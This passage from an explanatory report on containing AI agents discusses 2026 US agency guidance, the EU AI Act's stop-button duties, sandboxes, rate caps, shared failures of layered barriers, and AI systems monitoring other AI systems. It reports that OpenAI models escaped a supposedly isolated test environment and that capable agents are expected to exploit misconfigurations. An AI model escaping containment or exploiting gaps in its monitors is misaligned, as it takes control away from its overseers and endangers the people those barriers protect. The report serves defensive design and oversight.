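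The October guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit those that deploy them. They include single-use infrastructure, network access limited to approved addresses, and ways to stop an agent quickly. Another, which applies at the same stage as the restart that killed Regina Elsea, is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.

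NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, and recommend criteria and severity scores for both near-misses and incidents. If companies followed this advice and published the results, researchers would have some of the harmless cases that are missing from the records of guns, robots and agents. The agencies still list severity scoring as an area for future work.

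NIST (2026) published a draft report in November on attacks against agents and the defences against them, and is taking comments until 18 December.

The main binding law is the European Union's AI Act, which already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Its article on human oversight requires that people in charge of a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and that they know about the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for eight categories of high-risk use, and that others will follow in August 2028. The delay does not change what the duties require. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act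 demands too much of high-risk systems, argues that the EU has only bought itself time.

The Act's categories are based on a system's purpose, such as running critical infrastructure or selecting job applicants. An agent that tidies a customer database would usually fall outside them, however much data it could delete. The law therefore reflects the hazard of the task more closely than how much the agent can affect, and the two can differ widely.

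AI developers have built some of these measures into their products. For example, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox. But OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, so a developer's own use of a measure is weak evidence that it works. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent external auditors, who could check these measures.

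### Costs and gaps

Containment makes agents slower and less useful. A legitimate clean-up of 12,000 records takes ten minutes at 20 records a second, but three hours and 20 minutes under a limit of one a second. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) compares protective measures by their effect on security, autonomy, usability and delay, a reasonable list of what an operator has to weigh. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the aim as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

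Containment can also let an agent work with less supervision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* points out that the sandbox in Codex CLI is what makes its fully automatic mode acceptable. An agent that can damage only a copy doesn't need permission for every step, so a person can leave it to work for hours. For the same reason, working on a copy seems better than a rate cap for most office tasks. It requires some storage and one review at the end.

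Safeguards also add complexity, as Perrow warned and as the safety pole in Michigan showed. In the opening table, for example, the cap of one deletion a second and the cut-off at 100 deletions a minute each work alone. When they are combined, the cap holds deletions to 60 a minute, so the cut-off never triggers and the job deletes 600 records instead of the 100 it would delete with the cut-off alone. Counting deletions over the whole job would fix this, but someone would first have to think of testing the two measures together.

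Some containment measures add far less machinery than others. Withholding a permission adds none, like leaving an empty strip of ground between two machines. Separate accounts and separate copies add little. Monitors, thresholds and borrowed permissions with prices add more, so it makes sense to use them for the risk that remains after the simpler measures are in place.

A capable agent may find gaps that a random fault would never hit, as OpenAI's models did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The best response is to rely less on barriers and more on keeping anything valuable out of the agent's reach. If a test machine holds no real credentials or customer data and connects only to other test machines, an agent that escapes its sandbox has gained little. Caps and external stops then limit what happens if it gets further.

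Containment becomes less reliable as agents become more capable, because a complex system probably has connections that nobody knows about, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. For the strongest agents, the model's own behaviour has to provide part of the protection, so the argument over intent is relevant to how much containment can achieve. Containment still helps in the meantime, because if an agent needs many hours to find a gap, anyone monitoring it has that time to notice.

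Several barriers may also share one weakness. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes by supposing that a fraction *β* of each barrier's failures affects both at once:

*P*(both fail) ≈ *β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, both barriers fail about once in 925 attempts, nearly 11 times as often as independent barriers would. A third barrier with the same shared weakness would hardly help, because that weakness alone would make all three fail once in 1,000 attempts.

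This is a concern where one AI system monitors another. According to CyberScoop, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. CyberScoop interprets the October guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone, but the passage it quotes calls only for both humans and AI systems to test the controls before use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends several independent monitoring systems but also suggests that redundant agents check one another's work. The second suggestion has less support, since neither the Patriot units nor the agents in Srinivasan's experiments reliably caught one another's mistakes.

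Varying what the barriers depend on is more useful. A model that reads transcripts, a fixed limit in the database and a person who sees the result are unlikely to fail for the same reason, as long as one compromised account cannot switch them all off.

### Robots, weapons and infrastructure

Some of these measures come from machinery. A robot's end-stops are a narrow permission, its reduced speed is a rate cap, and lockout is a stop that doesn't need the robot's cooperation. These measures still apply when an AI model controls a robot arm, provided that the limits stay in the hardware or in a separate controller that the model cannot alter. NIST, NSA and CISA count unauthorised movement of physical equipment as a possible control incident, so the same guidance applies in principle.

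Backups and rollback do not carry over from software agents to robots, because they cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Human approval does not carry over either when the harm takes less than a second. Cutting a robot's power is appropriate before contact, but if the arm is already pinning someone, it must also let go, which the Michigan robot did not do. Anyone can measure a robot arm's reach with a tape measure, which is not possible for a software agent. Fences around robots mainly keep people out, while containment of a software agent has to hold in a system that may keep trying to get out.

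For weapons, the equivalent of permissions is the set of zones and target types the crew has authorised, and the equivalent of a cap on total actions is the ammunition supply, as in Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons. Approving each launch is possible when there are minutes to decide, but becomes a formality when there are only seconds. Delay can also kill the people the weapon protects, a risk that doesn't arise in a database clean-up. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

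Infrastructure is different because switching it off can itself cause harm. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and cutting a hospital's power endangers patients. If an agent adjusting a power grid is stopped abruptly, control has to pass to a simpler automatic system or to operators who are ready for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises designers to let a system keep part of its function when other parts fail, which is the right principle, though it takes far more work than cutting a robot's power. Staged release works well for infrastructure, because operators can change one substation or region at a time and wait before changing the next. Automatically transferring work from a failed part to its neighbours works badly, as Microsoft found with its email servers. An agent that controls several parts of a network therefore needs a limit on how much load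 it can move at once, as well as on what it can switch off.
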